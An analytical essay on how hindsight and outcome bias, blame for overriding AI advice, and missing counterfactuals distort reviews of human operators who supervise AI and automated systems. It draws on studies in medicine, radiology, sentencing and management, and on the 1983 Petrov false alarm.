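According to Roese and Vohs, people show more hindsight bias when an event has a straightforward causal explanation. A surprising event can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation for the surprise. Incident investigators look for such explanations, so readers of a thorough investigation may be more convinced that the operator should have seen the accident coming than readers of a superficial one.

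### A flood and an anaesthetic

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995), 76 Stanford undergraduates considered whether the city of Duluth should pay someone $100,000 a year to operate a new drawbridge in winter. The operator could raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to get stuck under it and dam the river. A flood would cost $1,000,000, so under the Learned Hand formula the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%, which is again C/H.

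Some participants acted as a planning committee deciding whether the city should hire a bridge operator. Others acted as jurors after the city had decided against hiring one, a barge had lodged under the bridge, and the river had flooded a bakery. Both groups heard the same actors give nearly the same testimony, and the judge told the jurors to use the probability of a flood as it stood when the city made its decision. Six of the 25 planners (24%) would have hired the operator, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge also warned roughly half of the jurors about hindsight, which made no noticeable difference.

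If anything, the testimony favours the planners. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and a flood also required something to block the bridge. But Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the experiment can't show which group judged the risk better, and that people may underrate dangers that have not yet occurred. A trial also invites blame, unlike a planning meeting.

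The jurors gave higher probabilities than the planners overall, but among people who reached the same decision the estimates were similar. Those who favoured the operator averaged about 16% as planners and 18% as jurors. Some jurors may have decided that the city should pay and then picked a number above 10% to match. If so, outcome bias explains part of the gap between the two groups. A reviewer who estimates the risk after reaching a verdict could also choose a number to fit it.

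Kamin and Rachlinski expect people who anticipate such verdicts to take precautions that cost more than they are worth. The same incentive could affect overseers of AI. If reviewers tend to overestimate the risk fivefold after an accident, an overseer whose threshold for stopping the AI is a 0.5% chance of harm can avoid blame only by stopping it whenever the chance exceeds 0.1%. Most of those extra stops would not be worth making.

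The best-known test on professionals is *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991). The researchers took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had injured a patient, temporarily in some and permanently in others. For each case they wrote a second version that changed only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthesiologists to rate the care, showing each of them only one version of any case. When the injury changed from temporary to permanent, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points. When it changed from permanent to temporary, the share rose by 28 points. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

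*Hindsight bias and outcome bias in the social construction of medical negligence* (Hugh and Dekker, 2009) classes this result as outcome bias, because the anaesthesiologists rated the care and did not estimate any probabilities. That label seems to fit what was measured. But the cases included no agreed risk figure, so some anaesthesiologists may have condemned the care because a permanent injury made the danger look more obvious. The experiment can't separate this hindsight effect from a direct effect of the outcome on the ratings.

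Agreement between reviewers, even unanimity on a review board, is no safeguard against either bias, because the reviewers may all share it. Cooper's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* reports a talk in which Cheney described a related study of pairs of reviewers. The pairs agreed only slightly about care that had led to temporary injuries. They agreed better about permanent injuries, which Cheney attributed to a permanent injury pushing both reviewers towards condemning the care.

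A newer study with the same kind of design found a similar effect. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?* (2025), 62 Dutch supervisors scored trainees' diagnostic decisions at 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, on a scale where 5 or less meant insufficient. All of these studies used written cases or staged hearings. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, warns that such findings may not fully apply to real work. Real reviewers have more time and documents, but they also meet the injured person's family.

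### How the other alarms drop out

Knowing the result also changes which facts seem important. Fischhoff's students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage, including that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who had read that the British won rated this fact 5.8, while those who had read that the Gurkhas won rated it 4.1. Students who had to ignore the ending still believed they would have noticed which facts mattered.

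Fischhoff drew on Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, in which she wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." In a later essay, *Hindsight bias*, he recalls her account of critics blaming the American naval commander, Husband Kimmel, for missing signals that had been buried in noise before the attack.

Suppose an operator supervises software agents and receives 400 warnings a month that an agent may be about to damage protected files. On average, real damage follows one of the 400, and nothing on the screen distinguishes that warning from the rest. If the damage does 1,000 units of harm and each stop does 5, stopping the agent every time would do 2,000 units of harm a month to prevent 1,000, so the operator is right to let the agents continue. Then an agent deletes a customer's database. An investigator works backwards from the deletion and finds a warning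 40 seconds earlier. The incident file omits the other 399 warnings because nothing happened after them. Without them, the risk looks close to certain instead of 0.25%, and the operator appears to have ignored a clear alarm.

The same thing can happen to someone who did intervene. A safety driver brakes hard for a pedestrian, and the car behind hits the vehicle. Investigators find that the dashboard had shown a box around the pedestrian, which meant that the software had detected the person and was likely to brake. In their report, they treat the box as a clue that the driver missed. But the driver had seen dozens of boxes, and may have seen the car fail to slow for a boxed object before.

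David Woods, Richard Cook and Sidney Dekker, who study safety in medicine and aviation, have argued for decades that reviewers should reconstruct how the situation looked to the people in it. Hugh and Dekker quote Cook and Woods as calling hindsight bias the greatest obstacle to evaluating human performance in complex systems after bad outcomes. A commentary printed with Fischhoff's paper quotes Woods and colleagues on what reviewers tend to leave out, including uncertainty, competing demands on attention, and situations in which any choice could draw blame. Cook and Woods examine what knowledge a person could bring to mind, what the person was attending to as events unfolded, and which goals conflicted.

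Dekker's *Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* compares the person under investigation to someone inside a tunnel who cannot see where it leads, while the investigator stands outside and can see both ends. Dekker warns against picking fragments from the record because they fit the known ending. The investigator should lay out events in the order the person met them, and establish how the situation looked at each stage and what the person was trying to achieve. The investigator should also separate data that were available somewhere in the system from data the person could realistically have noticed.

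For the operator with 400 warnings, the reviewer would consider the other 399 too, along with what else was on the screen, how many agents the operator was watching, and whether managers had complained about needless stops. The reviewer could then ask how often similar warnings in similar circumstances had led to damage. That frequency is a far better estimate of p than the impression left by the incident file.

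Reviewers who reconstruct a decision still know how it turned out, and according to the commentary on Fischhoff's paper, they may overestimate how noticeable the relevant information was. They may also excuse too much. Almost any action makes sense once a reviewer has adopted the person's beliefs and goals, even the action of the driver who misread the dashboard light, so the reviewer still has to ask what the person should have known.

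### Stanislav Petrov's decision

Hindsight can inflate praise as well as blame. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a bunker south of Moscow, where the Soviet military monitored satellites used to detect American missile launches. A siren sounded, a screen showed the word "launch", and within minutes the computers had reported five missiles. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. No missiles arrived, and investigators later concluded that the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. The computers were not AI in the modern sense, but like a person overriding AI, Petrov rejected an automated system's conclusion under time pressure.

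Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He had learned to expect an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the five reported seemed too few. The warning system was new, and he did not trust it. Officers checking the satellite images could see no missile, and ground radar had not confirmed an attack.

Other facts favored treating the alert as real. The computers gave it their highest reliability rating and repeated that rating for each missile. Under the procedures, officers were to rely on the computer readings. Ground radar could not detect missiles until they rose above the horizon, so the lack of radar confirmation in the first minutes was weak evidence of a false alarm. Relations with the United States were very tense, partly because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

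Readers who know that clouds caused the alarm tend to find the first set of facts decisive. If the missiles had been real, an inquiry could easily have used the second set to fault the duty officer for dismissing five consecutive warnings, contrary to procedure, because of a theory about how Americans start wars.

Petrov did not claim to have known that the alarm was false. He told the Washington Post in 1999 that he had a funny feeling in his gut and put the odds at 50-50 at best. In a 2013 BBC interview he said that he had never been absolutely sure. These are late recollections, but people usually misremember being more confident in a judgement that proved right, not less, so his doubt is probably genuine. No record from the night can settle how sure he was. His superiors reprimanded him for failing to keep the log, and he replied that he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in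 the other.

The override was successful, since no nuclear war followed. Whether it was needed is unknown, because the Soviet leaders might have waited for radar confirmation even if Petrov had passed the alert on as real. Whether it was justified depends on the chances and the stakes as they stood that night. Let a be the chance that the attack was real, S the extra harm from dismissing a real attack, r the chance that Soviet leaders would launch in response to a false alarm, and W the harm of the resulting war. Dismissing the alert was better than confirming it if

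aS < (1 − a)rW.

At Petrov's 50-50 odds, this reduces to S < rW. If r was 10%, dismissing the alert was right as long as losing the warning of a real attack was less than a tenth as bad as starting a nuclear war by accident. A warning could only have helped the Soviet Union protect some of its leaders and retaliate; it could not have stopped the missiles. Someone who thinks retaliation would have saved nobody can easily defend Petrov's decision even at 50-50. His commanders might have disagreed, because deterrence depended on the United States believing that Soviet officers would pass such alerts on.

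The good outcome can also obscure a criticism of Petrov's decision. If he thought the odds were even, he could have said so and recommended waiting for radar, instead of calling the alarm false. Perhaps he feared that frightened leaders would hear only the word "attack", which would be a good reason for sounding more certain than he was. Whether that reason was good enough does not depend on the later discovery about sunlight on clouds, and the answer would be the same if five real missiles had arrived.

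## How people judge someone who went against a machine

If the missiles had been real, Petrov would have rejected a correct warning from a computer. Anyone who overrides an AI takes a similar risk. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) quotes the legal scholar Harry Surden on a judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score. If the defendant then commits a crime, critics can point to a precise-looking prediction that the judge ignored, so Surden thinks the judge is safer following the score.

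Other legal scholars worried about the opposite danger in medicine. Courts tend to measure doctors against standard care, so a doctor who follows an AI's advice to depart from it might lose a lawsuit that a more conventional colleague would win. Researchers have tested both predictions by describing a decision that ended badly, varying the AI's advice, and asking people to judge the decision-maker.

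### One patient and two doses

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first test of this kind, run on American adults in March 2020. Participants read about a physician treating a woman with ovarian cancer at a hospital that routinely uses an approved AI system to suggest chemotherapy doses. The AI recommends either the standard dose, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard one, 4,500 mg. The physician either accepts the recommendation or gives the other dose. The treatment harms the patient in all four versions. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

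Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, used the same case again in 2023 and 2024. They recruited ordinary adults in the United States and Germany, and also German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on independent medical experts where American courts rely on juries. The participants imagined that the patient had sued. They learned that the physician's decision had undoubtedly caused the harm, and that they only had to judge whether careful practitioners could have acted the same way. After exclusions, 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians remained. The average ratings were as follows:

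| Participants | Standard dose advised, physician accepts | Standard dose advised, physician rejects | Nonstandard dose advised, physician accepts | Nonstandard dose advised, physician rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (Tobia and colleagues) | 5.77 | 3.87 | 5.09 | 4.55 |
| US adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults, 2023 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
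| German physicians, 2023–24 (Tacconelli and colleagues) | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 (misprinted as 60.07) | 5.79 |

All four groups gave their lowest rating to the physician who rejected advice to use the standard dose. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, Tacconelli and colleagues found that ratings for accepting and rejecting the advice were statistically equivalent in all three of their samples. These results give little support to the worry about unusual advice. A physician who followed the AI's advice to give five times the normal dose and harmed the patient was rated about the same as one who rejected it and harmed the patient with the normal dose.

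"Statistically equivalent" is generous here, because the test only had to rule out a difference of half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points. Even the American participants' 0.71-point gap for standard advice is smaller than that. But the estimate for nonstandard advice was more precise than the test required. Among the Americans, the likely range for the advantage of accepting nonstandard advice was −0.10 to 0.36 points, so any real difference is probably small.

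Rejecting standard advice combines two things that people might dislike, since the physician both overrides the AI and gives an unusual dose. The effect of the override alone is easier to see by comparing physicians who gave the *same* dose. In 2023, American participants rated a physician who gave 900 mg at 5.45 if the AI had advised it and 5.03 if the AI had advised against it. They rated a physician who gave 4,500 mg at 5.16 and 4.74. The gap is 0.42 points both times. The same subtraction for each group gives the rating lost by going against the AI:

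| Participants | Physician gave the standard dose | Physician gave the nonstandard dose |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| US adults, 2023 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| German adults, 2023 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Americans, then, marked the physician down by the same amount for going against the AI, whichever dose the patient received. This also explains why they rated accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice almost equally. In 2023, a physician who rejected it lost 0.42 points for going against the AI but gained 0.29 for giving the standard dose, a net loss of 0.13. The German figures are less regular, and two of the four gaps (0.07 and 0.24) are too small to distinguish from chance. The German physicians rated the nonstandard dose as highly as the standard one when the AI had recommended it, which suggests that they gave its advice considerable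 weight. But only about 60 of them rated each version, all from four academic hospitals, and few may have had a court expert's experience.

The American penalty for overriding was about three times as large in 2020 as in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, but the two studies can't establish a trend because they recruited through different companies and filtered participants differently. Tobia and colleagues dropped about a third of their participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli and colleagues dropped nearly half of their American sample for not finishing or for failing attention checks.

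It is reasonable to rate a physician somewhat lower for going against the AI, because its recommendation was part of what the physician knew when choosing. If a hospital has adopted a tool and regulators have approved it, its advice is some evidence about which dose is better, and a physician who goes against it without a good reason has made a worse decision. How much lower the rating should be depends on how accurate the AI is and on what the physician knew that the AI didn't.

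Tobia and colleagues point out a second complication. The physician's choice always caused the harm, so participants could infer that the AI had been right if the physician rejected its advice and wrong if the physician accepted it. They were more forgiving of a physician who followed bad advice than of one who rejected good advice, even though the physician could not have known which it was. This may be the same effect that Baron and Hershey found when gamblers got lower ratings after participants learned that the option not taken would have paid off. If so, part of the penalty is for turning down what later proved to be the right answer and the rest is for disagreeing with the AI at all, but the chemotherapy experiments can't separate the two.

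### Radiologists in front of mock juries

In a 2025 experiment by the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein and colleagues, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two lawsuits against radiologists (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. The other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after the delay in treatment. The researchers kept the radiologist's error in each case the same and changed only what the AI had found.

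When the account of the brain bleed did not mention AI, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient. Half did when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. The AI's disagreement thus hurt the radiologist's defence considerably more than its agreement helped, even though the radiologist had missed the same bleed on the same scan each time.

Again, some of this is fair. A radiologist who has seen an AI's warning has more reason to look hard at the scan, so missing the bleed is less excusable. But the strength of that reason depends on what share of the AI's warnings are false, and a lawsuit gives a misleading impression of that share. Suppose an AI flags 100 scans and only 10 of them show a bleed. A radiologist dismisses all 90 false flags and, by mistake, one of the real ones. Of these 91 overrides, 90 were correct, but only the mistaken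 one can lead to a lawsuit over a missed bleed. The jury never hears about the 90 patients whom the radiologist spared unnecessary treatment.

Jurors can be more lenient toward a radiologist when they know how often the AI is wrong. Bernstein's team told some participants the AI's false omission rate, the share of scans it clears that actually contain the abnormality. In the version where the AI had also missed the bleed, this reduced the share siding with the patient from half to about a third. Perhaps participants who learned that the AI regularly misses some bleeds thought this one was hard to see. Bernstein suspects that people tend to imagine AI as something like magic, and says they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn it makes mistakes.

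A follow-up by the same team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, varied the radiologist's procedure instead. Its 282 participants again judged the brain bleed case. The AI correctly flagged the scan, the radiologist overrode it, and the patient received a blood-thinning drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's finding, and 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it, and 74 of 140 participants (52.9%) sided with the patient.

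The scan, the AI's warning, the wrong conclusion and the injury were all the same, so the 22-point drop came entirely from what participants learned about how the radiologist had worked. It brought the figure down to roughly its level without AI in the first experiment. This is encouraging because it shows that people who know about a terrible outcome can still respond to evidence of care. It is less clear whether the second reading deserved so much credit, since a radiologist who has already decided that a scan is normal may look again mainly to confirm that opinion. According to AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, nobody yet knows whether two readings would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

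### Judges who ignored a risk score

Ozer and colleagues tested Surden's prediction directly, and it failed. Their participants read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, the judge followed a recommendation of probation or overrode a recommendation of prison from an algorithm, a probation officer, or both. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge on a ten-point scale, which Ozer and colleagues rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

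In the first experiment, with more than 2,700 people from two samples, participants blamed the judge more when the judge had followed the algorithm (by 9% of the scale) or overridden it (by 6%) than when the judge had decided alone. The difference between following and overriding was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between advice from a machine and advice from a person. Participants blamed the algorithm for bad advice, but this didn't reduce the blame they gave the judge. A second experiment, with 1,423 people in March 2022, found no significant differences between deciding alone, following and overriding.

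The contrast with the medical studies is smaller than it looks. Like the second chemotherapy table, these surveys keep the decision the same and change only what the AI advised. Compared this way, the American adults of 2023 rated an override 0.42 points lower, or 7% of the scale's six-point range. The German adults rated it about 3% lower on average, while the survey on judges found a difference of about 3% in the other direction. Only the American result from 2020, at 20%, is far from the rest. The evidence from ordinary people therefore suggests a modest penalty for overriding a medical AI and no detectable penalty for overriding a sentencing algorithm.

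Several things could explain the remaining difference. The medical studies asked whether other careful practitioners could have made the same decision, and if those practitioners use the same AI, its advice is directly relevant to the answer. Ozer and colleagues asked about blame, which is a looser idea. A drunk driver's own choice also came between the judge's decision and the death, while the chemotherapy harmed the patient directly. People may also expect different things from judges and doctors. In the second experiment, participants who read that the judge had followed the algorithm tended to think that the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so assigned more blame. Ozer and colleagues treat this explanation cautiously, because unmeasured factors can easily bias the statistical method behind it.

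Blame also varied with participants' trust in experts, which the averages did not show. Compared with people who trusted experts least, those who trusted them most assigned about 33% more blame when the judge had overridden the algorithm and about 17% less when the judge had followed it. Surden's prediction may therefore hold for an audience that trusts expert advice. Such people probably make up a larger share of hospital review boards and engineering departments than of the general public, so a survey of the public could underestimate how harshly those groups would judge an override.

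The surveys covered only one of the two errors a judge can make. Ozer and colleagues could not test the case of a judge who jails someone unnecessarily, because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime if released.

### Bonuses and AI teammates

Unlike jurors and survey participants, managers have a continuing relationship with the person they judge, and they can reward or punish an override long before anyone sues. Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam studied how managers do this in a laboratory experiment. According to an announcement on ResponseSource from their institutions, the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management and ESMT Berlin, decision-makers received an AI recommendation and chose whether to follow it or use their own judgement. Other participants, acting as managers, then set their bonuses. The managers paid less to people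 who had departed from the recommendation, even when the departure was the better decision and led to a better result. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) also reports that fear of such penalties led decision-makers to rely on the AI.

Outcome bias alone would not produce this pattern, because a manager who judged purely by results would have rewarded a successful override, perhaps too generously if it was lucky. If the announcement is accurate, the managers disliked the override itself, and a good result did not fully make up for it. The announcement doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the pay cut, so the penalty could be large or trivial. According to the announcement, some managers saw all of the AI's recommendations, some saw one and some saw none. Managers who don't know what the AI recommended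 can't punish anyone for ignoring it, so comparing these groups would help to show how much of the penalty comes from the disagreement.

A blog post about what seems to be the same research, *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that ended badly. That would matter because it would mean that overriding and a bad result together do more damage than their separate effects added up. But the post is a second-hand summary, and the schools' announcement doesn't mention this finding.

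People who work with AI can also face pressure to go against it. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) found that participants disregarded AI advice because they worried about how others saw them, even when those opinions had no effect on their pay.

Results also affect how people treat the AI. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people commanded a naval force in a computer game. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, each player decided how many of five aircraft would defend their own carrier and how many would attack the enemy's. One AI adviser made recommendations about defence and another about attack. Players could follow or override either, but the consequences of a choice took time to appear, and the final score reflected all the choices together.

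The timing of the defence mattered most. Players did best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. Yet after a bad game, players often left their defence unchanged and attacked later than before, against the attack adviser's advice. After a good game, they were more likely to keep attacking early. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong AI for their losses.

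That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Only 26 players' games were usable. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from changes in strategy, but a player who holds back attackers after a defeat may just want some aircraft in reserve. The researchers asked players after every game whether each adviser had given bad advice, but did not analyse the answers. No version of the game gave immediate feedback, so the study can't show that the delay caused the misplaced corrections.

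In this design, the advisers were fully trained in the medium and hard games but poorly trained in the easy ones, where players scored best. Anyone who rated the advisers by the final score would therefore tend to prefer the poorly trained ones. An organisation could make the same mistake if it judged a person's overrides by their results without considering how difficult each situation was.

### Separating the override from the outcome

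The stories about chemotherapy, radiology and sentencing all ended in harm. The researchers had good reason for this, since they were studying blame and legal liability, and malpractice cases usually require an injury. Their experiments measure how much an override changes the verdict after harm, but they can't measure outcome bias because none of the stories has a good ending for comparison. The experiments described earlier that did vary the ending, such as Baron and Hershey's, did not involve AI.

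An experiment that separated the two would cross them. A physician follows or overrides the AI, and the patient then does well or badly, which makes four versions. The figures below are invented, and show three patterns that such an experiment might find on a seven-point scale:

| Pattern | Followed AI, good result | Followed AI, bad result | Overrode AI, good result | Overrode AI, bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
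| Override penalty only | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Separate penalties | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.6 | 4.8 |
| Override penalty only after harm | 6.0 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The figures after a bad result are the same in every row, so an experiment in which the patient always comes to harm could not tell the patterns apart. In the first row, people think less of an override however it turns out, and there is no outcome bias. In the second, a bad result costs 0.8 points whether the physician followed the AI or not. In the third, it costs 0.8 points after following and 1.2 after overriding, so outcome bias is half as large again for overrides. The number that identifies this third pattern is the interaction,

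(override after good − override after bad) − (follow after good − follow after bad),

which is 0 in the first two rows and 0.4 in the third.

Detecting an interaction requires a large sample. Ratings in the chemotherapy studies had a standard deviation of about 1.6, so an experiment would need roughly 500 people per version, or 2,000 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 0.4 points. Detecting a simple difference of the same size between two versions takes about half as many people per version. Online panels can supply that many people, but Tacconelli and colleagues struggled to recruit even 248 usable physicians.

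The bonus experiment comes close to this design, because managers judged both people who had followed the AI and people who had overridden it, and saw good and bad outcomes. If the blog post is right, the findings partly resemble the third pattern, although according to the announcement, successful overrides lost money too. But it was a clean test only if the managers knew everything the decision-makers had known, including the AI's track record. A new experiment should also include a group that never learns the outcome, as Plaum and colleagues' study did.

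The experiment would also need to vary whether the AI was right, because the result of an override can reveal this. Suppose a physician rejects the AI's dose and the patient dies. Some participants would read that the AI's dose would have saved the patient, and others that it would have been just as deadly. If both groups criticised the physician equally, they would be objecting to the override or to the death. If only the first group was harsh, they would be objecting that the physician rejected a correct answer, even though the physician had no way of recognising it. An experimenter can specify what the rejected dose would have done, but in a real hospital no one can observe this, because the patient receives only one dose.

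## Why an override hides what the AI would have done

The result of an AI's choice is recorded only if a person lets the AI act. After an override, the record contains only what followed the override. Researchers call the missing result a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the person had let the AI act. Without it, even a reviewer free of outcome bias and hindsight bias can misjudge the override.

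### A thousand actions

Suppose a software agent attempts 1,000 actions in a month and its operators stop 100 of them. Ten of the stopped actions would have caused harm, and five of the other 900 do cause harm. The record therefore shows 100 stops with no harm afterwards and 900 uninterrupted actions with five harms.

A manager who worries about delays concludes that the operators stop the agent too often. The agent caused harm in 5 of the 900 actions they allowed, or 0.56%. At that rate, the 100 actions they stopped would have caused about half an incident in total, so the manager considers nearly all the stops a waste of time. A safety officer with the same record concludes that the operators don't stop the agent often enough, because every incident happened when nobody intervened.

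The manager is wrong to assume that the stopped actions were as safe as the rest. The operators stopped actions that looked dangerous, and 10% of those would have caused harm, 18 times the rate among the others. The safety officer wrongly counts the lack of harm after a stop as evidence that the stop was useful. A stopped action can't cause harm, whether or not it would have done so if allowed to continue. If the operators had picked 100 actions to stop at random, the record would also show no harm from those actions.

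Studying the record more carefully would not help. The number of harmful actions among the 100 could be anything from 0 to 100, and the record would be the same. With the costs used earlier, 1,000 for a harm and 5 for a stop, these are some of the possibilities:

| Stopped actions that would have caused harm | Harms recorded after stops | Harms recorded without stops | Share of all harmful actions that operators caught | Net benefit of the 100 stops |
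|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% | −500 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 17% | 500 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 67% | 9,500 |
| 50 | 0 | 5 | 91% | 49,500 |

The record does help answer a narrower question, whether the operators should also have stopped the other 900 actions. Those actions caused harm 0.56% of the time, just above the 0.5% threshold, so stopping them all would have cost 4,500 and prevented 5,000 in harm. At these costs, the safety officer happens to be right, but only narrowly and for a bad reason. The officer would be wrong if a stop cost 10 instead of 5. Five incidents are also too few to estimate the rate precisely, and the long-run rate could plausibly be 0.3% or 1%.

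The missing results also make the agent look safer than it is. The record shows 5 harms in 1,000 actions, but without the operators there would have been 15. An organisation that stopped supervising the agent because of the low figure would triple the harm. An operator who stopped every action would have no recorded harms, so a manager who promoted operators for low harm counts would be rewarding them for stopping the agent regardless of risk.

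Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) writes the recorded outcome as the true outcome multiplied by an indicator, which is 1 if the case was selected for observation and 0 otherwise. For overrides, the indicator is 1 when the person does not override the AI. Every stopped action therefore gets a recorded harm of 0, whatever it would have done. The paper adds that the problem gets worse when the decision-maker knows things that are not in the data. Suppose two attempts to delete a folder look identical in the log, but an operator stops one of them because a customer has just phoned to say that the folder is still in use. A reviewer who used the attempt that went ahead to estimate what the stopped one would have done would badly underestimate the danger. Statistical methods can sometimes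 correct for this, but they need more information than the log contains.

### A supervisor who keeps changing their mind

When no single override can be checked, a person may supervise an AI for years without learning how good it is. In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), Francis de Véricourt, one of the researchers behind the bonus experiment, and Huseyin Gurkan studied when this happens. They modeled a person who makes a long series of similar decisions with a machine's advice, such as whether to perform a biopsy.

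Each patient either has the disease or doesn't. The physician makes a diagnosis, the machine outputs another, and either can be wrong. The physician knows how accurate their own diagnoses are but not whether the machine's are more or less accurate, and assigns a probability to each possibility.

The physician then combines the two signals, giving the machine's more weight the more they trust it, and performs the biopsy if the probability of disease reaches a threshold. When the signals agree, the decision is easy. When they conflict, a physician who trusts the machine enough follows it, and one who trusts it little follows their own judgement. A physician with an intermediate level of trust performs the biopsy either only when both signals are positive or when at least one is, depending on the numbers.

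A biopsy shows whether the patient had the disease, and so whether the machine was right. Without a biopsy, the physician learns nothing, so their belief about the machine doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this *verification bias*, a term also used in research on diagnostic tests. After a biopsy, the physician uses Bayes' theorem to update the odds that the machine is the better kind. They multiply those odds by the probability that a better machine would have given that advice to such a patient, divided by the probability that a worse one would have.

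An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a better machine is right for 90% of both sick and healthy patients, a worse machine for 60%, and the physician for 75%. Each time a biopsy proves the machine right, the odds that it is the better one rise by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. Each time a biopsy proves it wrong, they fall by a factor of 0.4/0.1, or 4. Trust therefore grows in the long run only if the machine is right in more than about 77% of the cases that the physician verifies. For simplicity, suppose also that the threshold for a biopsy equals the share of patients who have the disease. The physician then follows the machine when they think it is more likely than not to be the better one, and otherwise follows their own judgement.

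Suppose the machine is better and 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease. While the physician trusts the machine, they biopsy everyone it flags, 90 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. The machine is right in only half of the biopsied cases, so the physician's trust in it falls. It also correctly cleared 810 healthy patients, but nobody biopsied them, so those results don't count in its favor.

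Once trust has fallen far enough, the physician goes back to their own judgement and biopsies 75 sick patients and 225 healthy ones. The machine had cleared many of these patients, so the biopsies now test its negative advice too. It is right about 90% of the 300, and trust recovers. The physician follows the machine again, sees its false alarms and loses faith, and the cycle repeats endlessly even though the machine is better than the physician throughout.

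A different failure can occur when most cases call for action. Suppose the machine is worse, and 800 of every 1,000 cases need some treatment that only works as a test of the diagnosis if the physician gives it. A physician who trusts the machine treats the 560 cases it flags and finds that it was right in 480 of them, or 86%. The 320 cases it missed go untreated and undiscovered, so trust keeps growing. The four combinations compare as follows:

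| Machine | Share of cases needing action | Machine right in verified cases, while the physician follows it | Machine right in verified cases, while the physician follows their own judgement | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 10% | 50% | 90% | Trust falls and recovers forever |
| Better | 80% | 97% | 90% | Physician learns that it is better |
| Worse | 10% | 14% | 60% | Physician learns that it is worse |
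| Worse | 80% | 86% | 60% | Physician may settle on either conclusion |

In the last row, whether the physician comes to trust the machine depends on early luck. A physician who starts out sceptical and sees a typical run of mistakes will reject it for good, while one who sees a good run may come to trust it and never learn that the run was lucky.

The general condition comes from the average change in the logarithm of the odds while the physician follows the machine. With the accuracies above, this change per case is

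s × h × ln(0.9/0.6) + (1 − s) × f × ln(0.1/0.4),

where s is the share of cases that need action, and h and f are the hit rate and false-alarm rate of the machine in use. For the better machine, the expression is zero when s is about 28%. At or below that share, the physician hesitates forever. For the worse machine it is zero at about 70%, and above that share the physician may wrongly trust it for good. de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that two such boundaries exist in general and that the one for the better machine is always lower.

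### How rational is this supervisor?

The physician in the model applies Bayes' theorem correctly to each biopsy but ignores every case without one, which a fully rational physician would not do. In an appendix, de Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a physician who also draws the right conclusions from the unverified cases always identifies the machine correctly in the end. In the example with 10% disease, a better machine flags 18% of patients and a worse one flags 42%, so the physician could tell them apart just by counting flags. In both failing rows of the table, giving the unverified cases about a third of their full weight is enough for the physician to identify the machine correctly.

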